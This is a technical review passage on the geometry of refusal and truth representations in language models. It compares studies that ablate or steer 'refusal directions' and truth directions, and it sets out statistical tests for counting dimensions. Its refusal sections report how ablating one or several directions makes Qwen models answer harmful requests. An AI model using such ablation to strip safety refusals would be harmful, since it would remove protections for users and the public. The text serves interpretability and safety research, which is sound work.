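Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, starts from harmful and harmless prompts but does not average them. The method trains a non-linear predictor f to tell the two classes apart from their activations. It then computes the gradient of f at each prompt and combines the gradients in the matrix

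$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that most affect the prediction. A linear predictor has the same gradient everywhere, so M would have rank one. A non-linear predictor can depend on different directions for different prompts.

We can apply this to the earlier example with two noisy subtypes at (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) and class B at the origin. If f is the logarithm of the exact odds, its gradient is close to (2, 0, 0) at the first subtype, close to (0, 2, 0) at the second, and (1, 1, 0) at the average of class B. For balanced classes, using only these three points, M has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1, 0) and about 0.93 along (1, −1, 0). The first is the direction of the mean difference, and the second is the direction lost when each class is averaged. So this method can find more than one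 direction from two labels, although the directions it finds depend on how well the predictor fits.

Winninger applied the method to four Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before answering, and to an older Qwen 2.5 model. In the smaller models, ablating one direction stopped at least half of refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 20% of harmful requests after ablating one direction, 62% after three and 73% after five. The 14-billion-parameter model answered only 19% even after ablating five. Ablating the mean difference instead gave 7% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Ablating random directions had no effect in either, so the results for several directions aren't just a side effect of damaging the model.

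These results challenge the view that one direction always suffices, but they don't establish how many dimensions the readout has. If the first direction is a poor estimate of the one the model uses, removing the second and third may just take out more of that same direction, as the extra rounds of iterative nullspace projection do.

The steering results give some support to this explanation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the first direction induced refusal. Adding the second did so for some prompts but quickly made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. The later directions were also much less effective at stopping refusal when Winninger left the first one intact. Most of them therefore don't qualify as refusal directions by the standard that Wollschläger and colleagues set for a cone. Winninger says the difference between ablation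 and steering could come from an implementation mistake or a misunderstanding of the geometry. The measurements are also a weak point, because the two language models used to judge the responses agreed only 84% of the time.

### When more dimensions don't help

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether additional directions improve control. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. Control should improve up to that number and then level off, whether they add directions to induce the behaviour or ablate them to suppress it. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

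In tests of subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and more dimensions brought little improvement. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing a one-dimensional refusal component from vectors that steer other behaviours best preserved their intended effects, and that removing more dimensions had no meaningful safety benefit.

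The levelling off is more informative than one successful direction would be, because Wang and colleagues tested whether additional directions helped. But if one direction already stops nearly all refusals, a second can't add much, even if it controls a separate mechanism. "One-dimensional" here describes how many directions are needed to control refusal, as in Claim 1, not how the model represents it.

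They also report that different directions had comparable effects. They derived subspaces from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts using clustering, principal component analysis, and singular value decomposition. All three methods gave effective directions in Qwen, but only clustering and singular value decomposition did in Llama. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is r itself, so it finds directions of variation around r. Singular value decomposition keeps the average, so its first direction will be close to r if r is large compared with the variation. The two methods that succeeded in Llama may therefore have found nearly the same vector. The success of principal component analysis in Qwen is better evidence of a different direction, although that direction could still overlap with r.

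The results were very different when Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, including harmless requests. They derived new subspaces from pairs of refusing and helpful responses to the same harmless questions, but even five-dimensional subspaces didn't give reliable control. Ablation left the refusals largely in place in Llama and made many responses incoherent in Qwen. The subspaces from harmful prompts also had little effect on these refusals.

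Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. They have good evidence that the two differ, at least in these two models, but weaker evidence that general refusal has a higher dimension, because a failed search doesn't show that no suitable direction exists. Their pairs also differ in the text of the responses, so the subspaces may describe the features of a written refusal rather than what causes the model to refuse. A single direction outside all of these subspaces could still control instructed refusal.

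## How a second label turns one truth direction into two

In 2023, researchers reported a single direction for truth in language models. In 2024, another group labeled each statement twice, as true or false and as affirmative or negated, and reported two directions. The same activations can give one direction or two, depending on which labels the researcher uses.

### One direction in 2023, two in 2024

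Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements followed simple templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and covered city locations, Spanish translations and number comparisons. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

A single vector could also change the models' judgements. LLaMA-2-13B was asked whether translations were true or false while its activations were shifted by the mean difference computed from city statements. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones), the shift scored 0.77. It scored 0.90 when used to make true statements look false. Adding negated city statements to the training data raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.97. This is evidence that Claim 1 holds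 for truth as well as refusal.

However, in the middle layers of this model, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and their negated versions separated along a roughly perpendicular one. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents both truth and a second feature, which might be the close association between a city and its country. This association correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones.

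Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted a vector for each feature. They used six topics, with 164 to 1,496 statements each, and negated every statement by inserting "not". Their main model was LLaMA 3 8B, and they found similar results in models from the LLaMA 2, Mistral and Gemma families. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is fully reversed. The first vector had an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. The second had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A classifier based mainly on the first vector was 93.9% accurate on new topics and 93.8% accurate on lies the model told in role-play scenarios.

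### Both results from the same four averages

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model that Bürger and colleagues fitted is

$$x = m + \tau g + \tau p\, s,$$

where g and s are vectors and m contains everything that doesn't depend on truth. The average activation is m + g + s for true affirmative statements and m − g − s for false ones. For negated statements, the averages are m + g − s and m − g + s. The mean-difference vector therefore depends on which statements the researcher includes:

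$$r_{\text{affirmative}} = 2(g+s), \qquad r_{\text{negated}} = 2(g-s), \qquad r_{\text{balanced pool}} = 2g.$$

In the balanced pool, half of each class is affirmative and half is negated, so s cancels out.

Suppose g = (1, 0), s = (0, 1) and m = 0. The difference of means is (2, 2) for affirmative statements, (2, −2) for negated ones and (2, 0) for the balanced pool. The first two vectors are perpendicular because their dot product is $4(|g|^2 - |s|^2)$, which is zero whenever g and s have the same length. Negated statements lie at (1, −1) if true and (−1, 1) if false. Both points have zero component along (2, 2), so a probe trained on affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Researchers studying the same concept in the same model could therefore report a single truth direction if they pool the statements, or two perpendicular ones if they analyze the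 groups separately.

The pooled difference also depends on the mix of statements. If 75% of each class is affirmative, it is (2, 1), about 27 degrees from g. Bürger and colleagues trained on a balanced mix, and the plain mean difference was 92.2% accurate on new topics, almost as good as their own classifier. We would expect this if the mean difference approximates 2g.

Two labels define four groups, whose averages can differ along up to three dimensions. One of these is the general difference between affirmative and negated statements, which Bürger and colleagues removed by subtracting each dataset's average. Their fit could then return at most two vectors, so the two it returned are not evidence that truth has exactly two dimensions.

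They have better evidence from a separate principal component analysis. They computed the average true and average false activation for each of 12 datasets (six topics, each in affirmative and negated form). These averages could have spanned 12 dimensions, but two components accounted for more than 60% of their variance. With affirmative statements alone, one component accounted for about 60%. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. Even so, they claim only that truth is "at least" two-dimensional. City statements remained separable after they removed both directions, which suggests further directions for individual topics.

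### Whether the second direction is part of truth

The product τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, so it is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". So s may represent whether the claim without "not" is correct, or simply whether the two names belong together, while g represents the truth of the whole sentence. We could call this one concept with two dimensions or two concepts with one dimension each, and the activations give no reason to prefer either description.

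The answer also depends on how we count dimensions. The averages for true affirmative and true negated statements, measured from the average false statement, span two dimensions. But suppose we add normal noise with variance 1 to the example. In a balanced pool, the odds that a statement at (x₁, x₂) is true are then

$$e^{2x_1}.$$

The second coordinate is irrelevant, so the central subspace for truth is the line along g. But if we know that a statement is affirmative, the odds become $e^{2(x_1+x_2)}$, which depends on both coordinates.

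### The angle changes with the layer and the model

A second label makes a second direction possible but doesn't guarantee one. If s were zero, affirmative and negated statements would give the same vector. If g and s are perpendicular, the cosine between the two vectors is

$$\frac{|g|^2-|s|^2}{|g|^2+|s|^2}.$$

The cosine between the two axes rises from −1 to 1 as g grows relative to s. Marks and Tegmark saw this progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

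Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both vectors across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, s accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12 they accounted for about 33% each, and by the middle layers g accounted for the larger share. If the vectors are perpendicular, these shares imply an angle of about 126 degrees between the affirmative and negated truth directions at layer 7, and 90 degrees at layer 12. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

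Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements separated most there. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. That seems right about the subspace's shape at layer 12, but the second direction is still real there.

The result also varies between models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in six topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard. For mean-difference probes in the simple model, it requires only that g be longer than s. The paper also used one layer per model, so some of the variation may come from the choice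 of layer.

### Cones for truth

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, used the cone search that Wollschläger and colleagues had applied to refusal. They had five Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models judge simple statements, answering only "Yes" or "No". They searched for directions that produced "Yes" when added on false statements and "No" when ablated on true ones.

One direction changed 98.6% to 100% of the answers. In the three larger models, directions sampled from five-dimensional cones changed an average of at least 97%. The average was 65% in Qwen 3B and 27% in Gemma 2B. The same search found no meaningful cone for sentiment.

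These cones are weak evidence that truth has several dimensions, because a readout that depends on one number also has a cone. The design also can't separate truth from the answer, because the correct answer was "Yes" for every true statement and "No" for every false one. The directions might therefore control a tendency to say "Yes".

Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the mean difference. In Gemma 2 9B, each cone's first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, and the other basis vectors had cosines of around a billionth. The researchers take this to show that the mean difference captures only one facet of truth. But activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions, so even a random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the mean difference. Values near a billionth suggest that the search itself forced the other basis vectors to be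 perpendicular to the mean difference.

### Transfer to other kinds of truth

If truth had a single direction in all contexts, a probe trained in one context should work in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others, but they were close to chance on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie because it went against what the user expected.

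The same equation describes the second case. Let p be +1 for ordinary prompts and −1 for inverted prompts, which ask for dishonesty. The label for honesty is then τp instead of τ. Subtracting the mean for dishonest statements from the mean for honest ones gives 2(g + s) under ordinary prompts, 2(s − g) under inverted prompts, and 2s in a balanced pool. A probe trained on the inverted prompts had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, as we might expect if g is longer than s. But under this simple model, a probe trained on the ordinary types would also score below chance on the inverted prompts, so the model doesn't fit the results completely.

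A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. They also extracted five perpendicular general directions by repeatedly training a probe and projecting out its direction. As with iterative nullspace projection, the number of rounds does not measure the number of dimensions.

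Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, are more sceptical of a general direction. They trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred between datasets of factual questions but mostly failed between subjects such as biology and mathematics, and most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5. The correctness of a model's answer is a different label from the truth of a statement in the prompt, so these results don't directly contradict those of Bürger and colleagues.

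The cosines may also exaggerate the differences. Two probes can differ along thousands of directions in which activations hardly vary, which lowers their cosine while barely affecting their predictions. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the test activations vary along it, the cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, up from 56%.

Successful transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie probe that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history in a small Qwen model, with 12 facts per subject, but warns that the probe may have learned the prompt template shared by all three subjects. A template can change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probes they trained were almost perpendicular to those trained without the question.

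### Comparing refusal with truth

The apparent contrast between one-dimensional refusal in Arditi and colleagues' study and multi-dimensional truth in Bürger and colleagues' study mostly disappears when we compare studies with similar methods. Arditi and colleagues compared two groups of prompts and measured the effect of interventions. Bürger and colleagues compared four groups of statements and measured how well directions separate the activations, leaving interventions to future work.

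| Method | Refusal | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two averages | One vector controls refusal in 13 models | One vector changes most judgements in LLaMA-2-13B |
| Averages for many groups | 11 vectors with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 | Two large components from 12 datasets |
| Search for cones | Up to five dimensions | Up to five dimensions |

Even the middle row may describe similar geometry in different terms. The six affirmative datasets give six truth vectors, and one component accounts for about 60% of their variance. If the vectors have equal lengths and every pair has cosine c, that component's share is

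$$\frac{1+5c}{6},$$

so a share of 60% implies a cosine of about 0.52. This is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found between categories of refusal. Bürger and colleagues interpret their result as a sign of one affirmative truth direction, while Joad and colleagues interpret theirs as distinct refusal directions.

A fair comparison of truth and refusal would use the same model, the same rule for choosing layers, the same number of groups, and the same test, whether that is reading the label from the activations or changing the model's behaviour. It would also need a second label for refusal that plays the role of negation. For example, we could combine "cause" and "prevent" with good and bad outcomes. Asking how to cause a panic is harmful and asking how to prevent one is harmless, but asking how to prevent a rescue is harmful. Here τ would mark whether the request is harmful,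 and τp whether the outcome it names is bad. If a layer represents both, the harmful-minus-harmless vectors for "cause" and "prevent" would differ, just as the truth vectors do for affirmative and negated statements. None of the refusal studies discussed so far crosses harmfulness with a second label in this way.

There could still be a real difference between refusal and truth. Refusal is a behaviour, so later layers may reduce many signals to one decision, whereas a model can use the truth of a statement differently in different tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, every category vector induced refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Ying and colleagues found that steering along most of the specific truth directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction weakened it. These effects were small, and the general direction partly reflected sycophancy,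 so the contrast only suggests a real difference.

Truth and refusal may also arise differently in training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that learned to separate true statements from false ones. True statements tended to occur together in its training text, so the distinction helped it predict later words. Models learn much of their refusal behavior in later safety training, which rewards a narrower kind of response. This might give refusal a simpler geometry. But a matched study could find more dimensions for refusal than for truth, since the reasons for refusing range from danger to missing information.

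## How to test how many dimensions a concept occupies

A concept's dimensions can be counted for its subtype averages, for information about the label, and for effects on behaviour. Each count needs a separate test, and each test must be able to find either one direction or several.

### Counting the directions that subtype averages span

The researcher divides class A into subtypes, such as kinds of harmful request, and subtracts the class B average from the average of each subtype. The subtype labels should not come from clustering the same activations. A clustering algorithm forms groups that lie far apart, so their averages will differ even if the activations contain only noise.

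The next step is to ablate r from each of these vectors. Since r is their weighted average, it lies in their span, and removing it lowers the rank by one (unless r is zero). Any remainder larger than sampling noise is evidence of a second direction. The noise gives every remaining vector some length, so the computed rank will almost always be one less than the number of subtypes, the highest possible value.

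To see how much noise to expect, the researcher can shuffle the subtype labels within class A many times and repeat the calculation. Each time, they multiply each remaining vector by the square root of its subtype's size, stack the results as rows of a matrix, and record the largest singular value. If the value for the real labels exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled values, the subtypes probably differ along a second direction. To look for a third, they remove the second as well and repeat the test. Shuffling labels between A and B would instead test whether the classes differ at all.

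Suppose the two-subtype example has 50 prompts at each of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), 100 class B prompts at the origin, and noise of variance 1 in every direction. After removing r, the squared singular value is about 202 for the real labels and about 4 for shuffled ones. With 4,096 noisy dimensions instead of three, the expected values are about 4,295 and 4,097. The shuffled values have a standard deviation of about 90, so the second direction is barely detectable. Collecting more prompts helps because the signal's contribution of 200 grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the noise's contribution stays the same.

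An inaccurate estimate of r can also produce a false second direction. If the subtypes differ only in how far they lie along r, removing the estimated direction leaves part of that difference behind. The estimate therefore needs plenty of prompts.

A positive result justifies the claim that the averages of these subtypes span at least two dimensions at this layer. Finer subtypes might reveal more dimensions. A negative result means only that the test found no second direction among these subtypes with this many prompts.

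### Testing for further information about the label

To test whether two directions predict the label better than one, the researcher fits the best predictor that uses a single weighted sum of the activations and the best predictor that uses two, then compares them on held-out prompts. The prompts must be held out because the two-direction predictor would fit the training prompts at least as well even if the second direction were useless.

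The predictors have to be non-linear. With noise of variance 1 and balanced classes, the best possible accuracy in the two-subtype example is 76% using only x₁ + x₂ and about 80% using both coordinates. A linear predictor wouldn't show this gain, because the class averages don't differ along the second direction.

The test also has to use the best single direction, which is often not r. Suppose the class averages differ by d = (1, 1), and both classes have normal noise with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. The best accuracy using only the component along d, the direction r, is 62%, and using both coordinates raises it to 70%. But the weighted sum x₁ + x₂/9 also reaches 70%, so one direction is enough, and a researcher who started from r would have counted two.

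A gain in accuracy on new prompts shows that at least two directions carry information about the label for that mix of prompts. The lack of a gain is weaker evidence that only one does, since the predictor may be too simple or there may be too little data. With 200 test prompts, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 4-point gain would be easy to miss.

A one-direction description can fit new data well without showing that the concept occupies only one dimension. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes each concept by a region around one axis, the average direction of its activations. Three limits define the region: the largest angle from the axis, the smallest length and the largest length. With limits fitted to 50 samples, the regions covered 94% of new samples on average.

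We should expect about this figure whatever shape the concept has. The most extreme of the 50 samples sets each limit, and a new sample falls outside any one limit about one time in 51, so the expected coverage is roughly 1 − 3/51, or 94%. A better test is whether the regions exclude other concepts. In balanced samples, where chance is 50%, only 50% to 55% of the images inside a region belonged to the concept on average, depending on the model and component. For words in one Qwen model, the figure was 79%.

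Tang and colleagues also plot how many samples lie within each angle of the axis, and suggest that flat stretches between steep rises indicate several clusters. The plot can reveal some subtypes, but not those in our example, because they all lie at 45 degrees to the axis, on opposite sides of the class average.

### Testing effects on behaviour

Researchers have to intervene to count the directions that affect behaviour. They choose several directions using one set of prompts, then ablate the first, the first two, and so on, measuring the behaviour on new prompts each time. For comparison, they ablate equal numbers of random directions. These should come from the part of the space in which activations vary, because ablating a random direction from the whole space usually removes little from the activations.

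Winninger ran this kind of test on the larger Qwen 3 models and found that ablating more directions stopped more refusals. Single directions from linear probes were ineffective in those models too, and Winninger concluded that refusal in large reasoning models occupies a multi-dimensional subspace.

However, a single signal can produce the same pattern if every estimate of it is imprecise. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the component along a direction b. Each of k vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with b, and the errors in these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Ablating all k vectors removes the following share of a signal along b:

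$$\frac{0.25\,k}{1 + 0.25\,(k-1)}.$$

This is 25% for one vector, 50% for three and 62.5% for five. A probe or a mean difference would also fail if it were another imprecise estimate of b.

A comparison with single directions inside the subspace can separate the two explanations. Let P be the projection onto the subspace. After ablation, the readout's weighted sum is

$$b\cdot(x - Px) = b\cdot x - (Pb)\cdot x.$$

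The effect depends on the subspace only through the single vector Pb. For every prompt, ablating the direction of Pb alone changes the sum by the same amount as ablating the whole subspace. In the example with five vectors, this direction is their average. So if the behaviour at a layer depends on one weighted sum, ablating a subspace can't outperform ablating the best single direction inside it. If ablating five directions clearly outperforms ablating any single direction in their span, the behaviour depends on more than one weighted sum. The equation applies to ablation at one layer, so a test that intervenes throughout the model would be harder to interpret.

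The prompts should contain different mixtures of signals, since a single direction can work by luck when all prompts are alike. Even if several directions work better than one, they might be successive stages of the same process, so the independence check of Wollschläger and colleagues is also useful. Passing both tests supports the claim that several directions separately affect this behaviour on these prompts. It doesn't show how much information the model holds but doesn't use for the behaviour. Joad and colleagues were similarly cautious, describing their interventions as tests of whether the directions are relevant to the representation, rather than as proof of causal mediation.

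### Sampling noise can make one vector look like several

Researchers often compare two mean-difference vectors by their cosine similarity and treat a low value as a sign of different directions. But two estimates of the same vector can also have a low cosine. Suppose the true difference is d, both classes have covariance Σ, and a researcher estimates d twice, using n new prompts per class each time. The error in each estimate has an expected squared length of 2 tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The errors are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product of the estimates, but they do make both estimates longer. The expected cosine is therefore approximately

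$$\frac{|d|^2}{|d|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions of variance 1 and |d| = 16, the cosine between two estimates from separate samples is 0.5 for n = 32 and 0.8 for n = 128. The signal is very strong, since the class averages lie 16 standard deviations apart. Even so, 11 estimates from separate samples of 32 prompts per class would span 11 dimensions, with pairwise cosines of about 0.5. The simplified version of the refusal vectors had the same geometry, but here all 11 vectors estimate a single direction.

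Repeating the estimate for one category shows how much of the difference between categories' vectors is noise. If the true vectors for two contrasts have equal length and their estimates are equally noisy, the cosine between the estimates is roughly the true cosine multiplied by the cosine between repeated estimates of the same vector. Dividing by the cosine between repeated estimates therefore corrects for noise. For the refusal vectors of Joad and colleagues, the cosine between estimates from small samples and from a large pool is 0.96, which implies about 0.92 between two small samples. The correction would therefore raise a typical cosine of 0.5 between categories only to about 0.54.

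Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes individual cosines less predictable, though the formula still gives their approximate average. With equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions and n = 32, the cosine would usually fall within about 0.03 of 0.5. If 60 dimensions contained all the variance, which is closer to what Venkatesh and Kurapath found in a Llama model, the cosine could easily be 0.15 above or below 0.5. Repeating the estimate on many separate samples would show this range.

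Sharing prompts between contrasts raises the cosine between their estimated directions. If both estimates use the same class B prompts, they share the error in that class's average, and the expected cosine at n = 32 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Even if neither contrast had a true difference, the shared error alone would give an expected cosine of 0.5. Researchers comparing categories should therefore give each one its own control prompts, or at least share prompts in the same way in the repeated estimates.

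### Different methods can give different vectors for one signal

A cosine of only 0.3 between a probe and a mean difference doesn't show that the concept has more than one dimension, because the two methods estimate different things. The mean difference estimates d, whereas the best linear classifier for two classes with the same normal noise follows Fisher's direction, $\Sigma^{-1}d$.

In the earlier example with Σ = diag(1, 9) and d = (1, 1), the classifier points along (1, 1/9), and its cosine with d is 0.78. There is still only one signal. The classifier gives the second coordinate less weight because it is noisier.

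The cosine can be much lower. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine can fall to

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}.$$

This is 0.6 for κ = 9 and about 0.3 for κ = 42. The variances of real activations probably differ by more than a factor of 42, so a cosine of 0.3 doesn't show whether there is one signal or several. A more useful check would be to compare the probe with Σ⁻¹r computed from separate prompts, although Σ⁻¹ is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

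Probes trained on the same data with different random seeds can disagree too. With 200 prompts in 2,000 dimensions, infinitely many linear classifiers usually separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Ordinary gradient descent changes a linear probe's weights only along combinations of the training activations. The weights keep their random starting values in the remaining 1,800 or more dimensions. Two probes can therefore have a low cosine similarity because of dimensions the training data give no information about. Starting all the weights at zero or penalizing large weights removes much of this disagreement.

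*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that two methods found different directions for refusals in which Qwen3-1.7B declines because it doesn't know the answer, rather than for safety. A probe trained to distinguish these refusals from wrong answers found a direction associated with the words that open a refusal. The mean difference had a different direction because it also contained the topics of the questions and how current their subject matter was. The choice of method therefore affects what the vector contains, but this result alone doesn't show whether this kind of refusal needs one direction or two.

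### The rounds of iterative nullspace projection are not dimensions

Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the data, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than chance. The directions are perpendicular because each classifier is trained on data that no longer contains the earlier directions.

The number of rounds is a poor count of the directions that carry information about the label, because it can be too high or too low. With d = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 9), only one direction is informative, but the first classifier's direction is about 39 degrees from d. Removing it leaves 62% of the length of d, so the classes still differ and the procedure needs a second round. In the balanced two-subtype example, two directions are informative, but the first classifier points along r by symmetry. Removing that direction makes the class averages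 equal, so the procedure stops after one round.

In *Removing refusal in LLMs*, a preliminary report from March, Rocchetti (2026) compared this procedure with the mean difference on five chat models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. The first direction was close to the mean difference, and the later ones added more noise than signal. Rocchetti concluded that refusal is low-dimensional. But we would also expect a classifier direction close to r in the two-subtype example, so the result doesn't support that conclusion over a richer geometry. Rocchetti also notes that the procedure is sensitive to its settings and may not have performed as well as it could.

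*Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, June 2026) reports a fuller comparison, also on five chat models. Removing all the directions was consistently weaker than ablating the mean difference. Reflecting activations, which reverses their components along the directions instead of setting them to zero, was competitive. Using only the leading directions kept most of the effect and barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. This fits the view that many of the later directions have little to do with refusal, but it doesn't show how many of the leading ones are separate.

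When the final projection P is a perpendicular projection, every nonzero singular value of I − P is exactly 1. The singular value decomposition of I − P that Rocchetti suggested for finding the most important directions therefore can't rank them or show where to stop. Any ranking has to come from elsewhere, such as the order of the rounds or the effect of each direction on new prompts.

The June paper also found that removal places activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, whereas reflection moves them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the model may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. However, arithmetic alone could produce the same result, whether or not the model encodes them differently. If harmful prompts have a component of 1 along some direction and harmless ones have −1, setting the component to zero puts both halfway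 between, and reversing its sign swaps them.

### Differences between prompt pairs also contain topics

When each harmful prompt has a harmless partner, a researcher can apply a singular value decomposition to the differences within pairs instead of averaging them. The decomposition can return many directions, but it doesn't identify which ones represent harmfulness. For example, paired questions about explosives and learning a language differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a direction may reflect the difference in topic.

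Suppose the first coordinate represents harmfulness and the second represents topic. Half of the pairs have the difference (1, 3) and the other half have (1, −3). The average is (1, 0), because the topic differences cancel. In the decomposition they don't cancel, since it uses squares:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\delta_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference for pair i. The first singular vector is the topic axis, and harmfulness comes second. A researcher who counted both as dimensions of harmfulness would be wrong about the larger one.

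This calculation doesn't depend on which prompt in a pair is labeled harmful. Swapping the two labels changes the sign of the difference $\delta_i$ but leaves $\delta_i\delta_i^\top$ the same, so labeling every pair by coin toss would give the same singular values and directions. Randomly flipping signs, as in the audit that *SteerCheck* describes, is therefore a useful baseline for the average but not for this decomposition.

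Choosing partners that share a topic reduces the problem, but other differences, such as tone or length, may remain. With randomly chosen partners, the average of $\delta_i\delta_i^\top$ is approximately $rr^\top + \Sigma_A + \Sigma_B$, where $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the within-class covariances, so the result includes all the ordinary variation among prompts. Averaging the differences within each subtype before the decomposition helps if every subtype covers a similar range of topics. Otherwise, the directions are only candidates, and the researcher has to test whether each one improves prediction or changes behaviour on new prompts.

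### Some counts change when a network is rewritten

Researchers also estimate the number of dimensions without labels, by counting the principal components that stand out from noise. One method, column-permutation parallel analysis, shuffles each coordinate's values separately among the tokens, which keeps the values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. It then counts the leading components of the real data that have more variance than the corresponding components of the shuffled data.

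Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, shows that this count can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. We can rotate a model's residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that the outputs stay the same, though some architectures allow only certain rotations. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the variances of the real data's components stay the same, but those of the shuffled data's components change.

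In one of Karasan's examples, all the variance lies along a single direction. If that direction is the first coordinate axis, shuffling the coordinate leaves its variance unchanged, so the real component has no more variance than the shuffled one and the count is zero. If we rotate the direction to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), shuffling produces three unrelated coordinates with 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 of the variance. The real component now stands out, so the count is one with at least 40 tokens and a 95% threshold.

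Karasan then tested small language models on passages retrieved to answer questions. In a control experiment that left the variances of the real components unchanged, rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. In the main experiment, which used five models and also rescaled each coordinate, the count changed for 79% of passages in the median comparison, but the median change was only two components from a typical count of 39. These counts describe all the variation within a passage, not the dimension of a concept, but they show that small differences in such estimates may come from the choice of coordinates rather than the model.

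The shuffled-label test for subtype averages doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It moves whole activations between groups instead of shuffling their coordinates, so rotating the data leaves every singular value unchanged for both real and shuffled labels. Cosines between mean differences also stay the same. But dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first, a common step before training a probe, would make the results depend on the coordinates.
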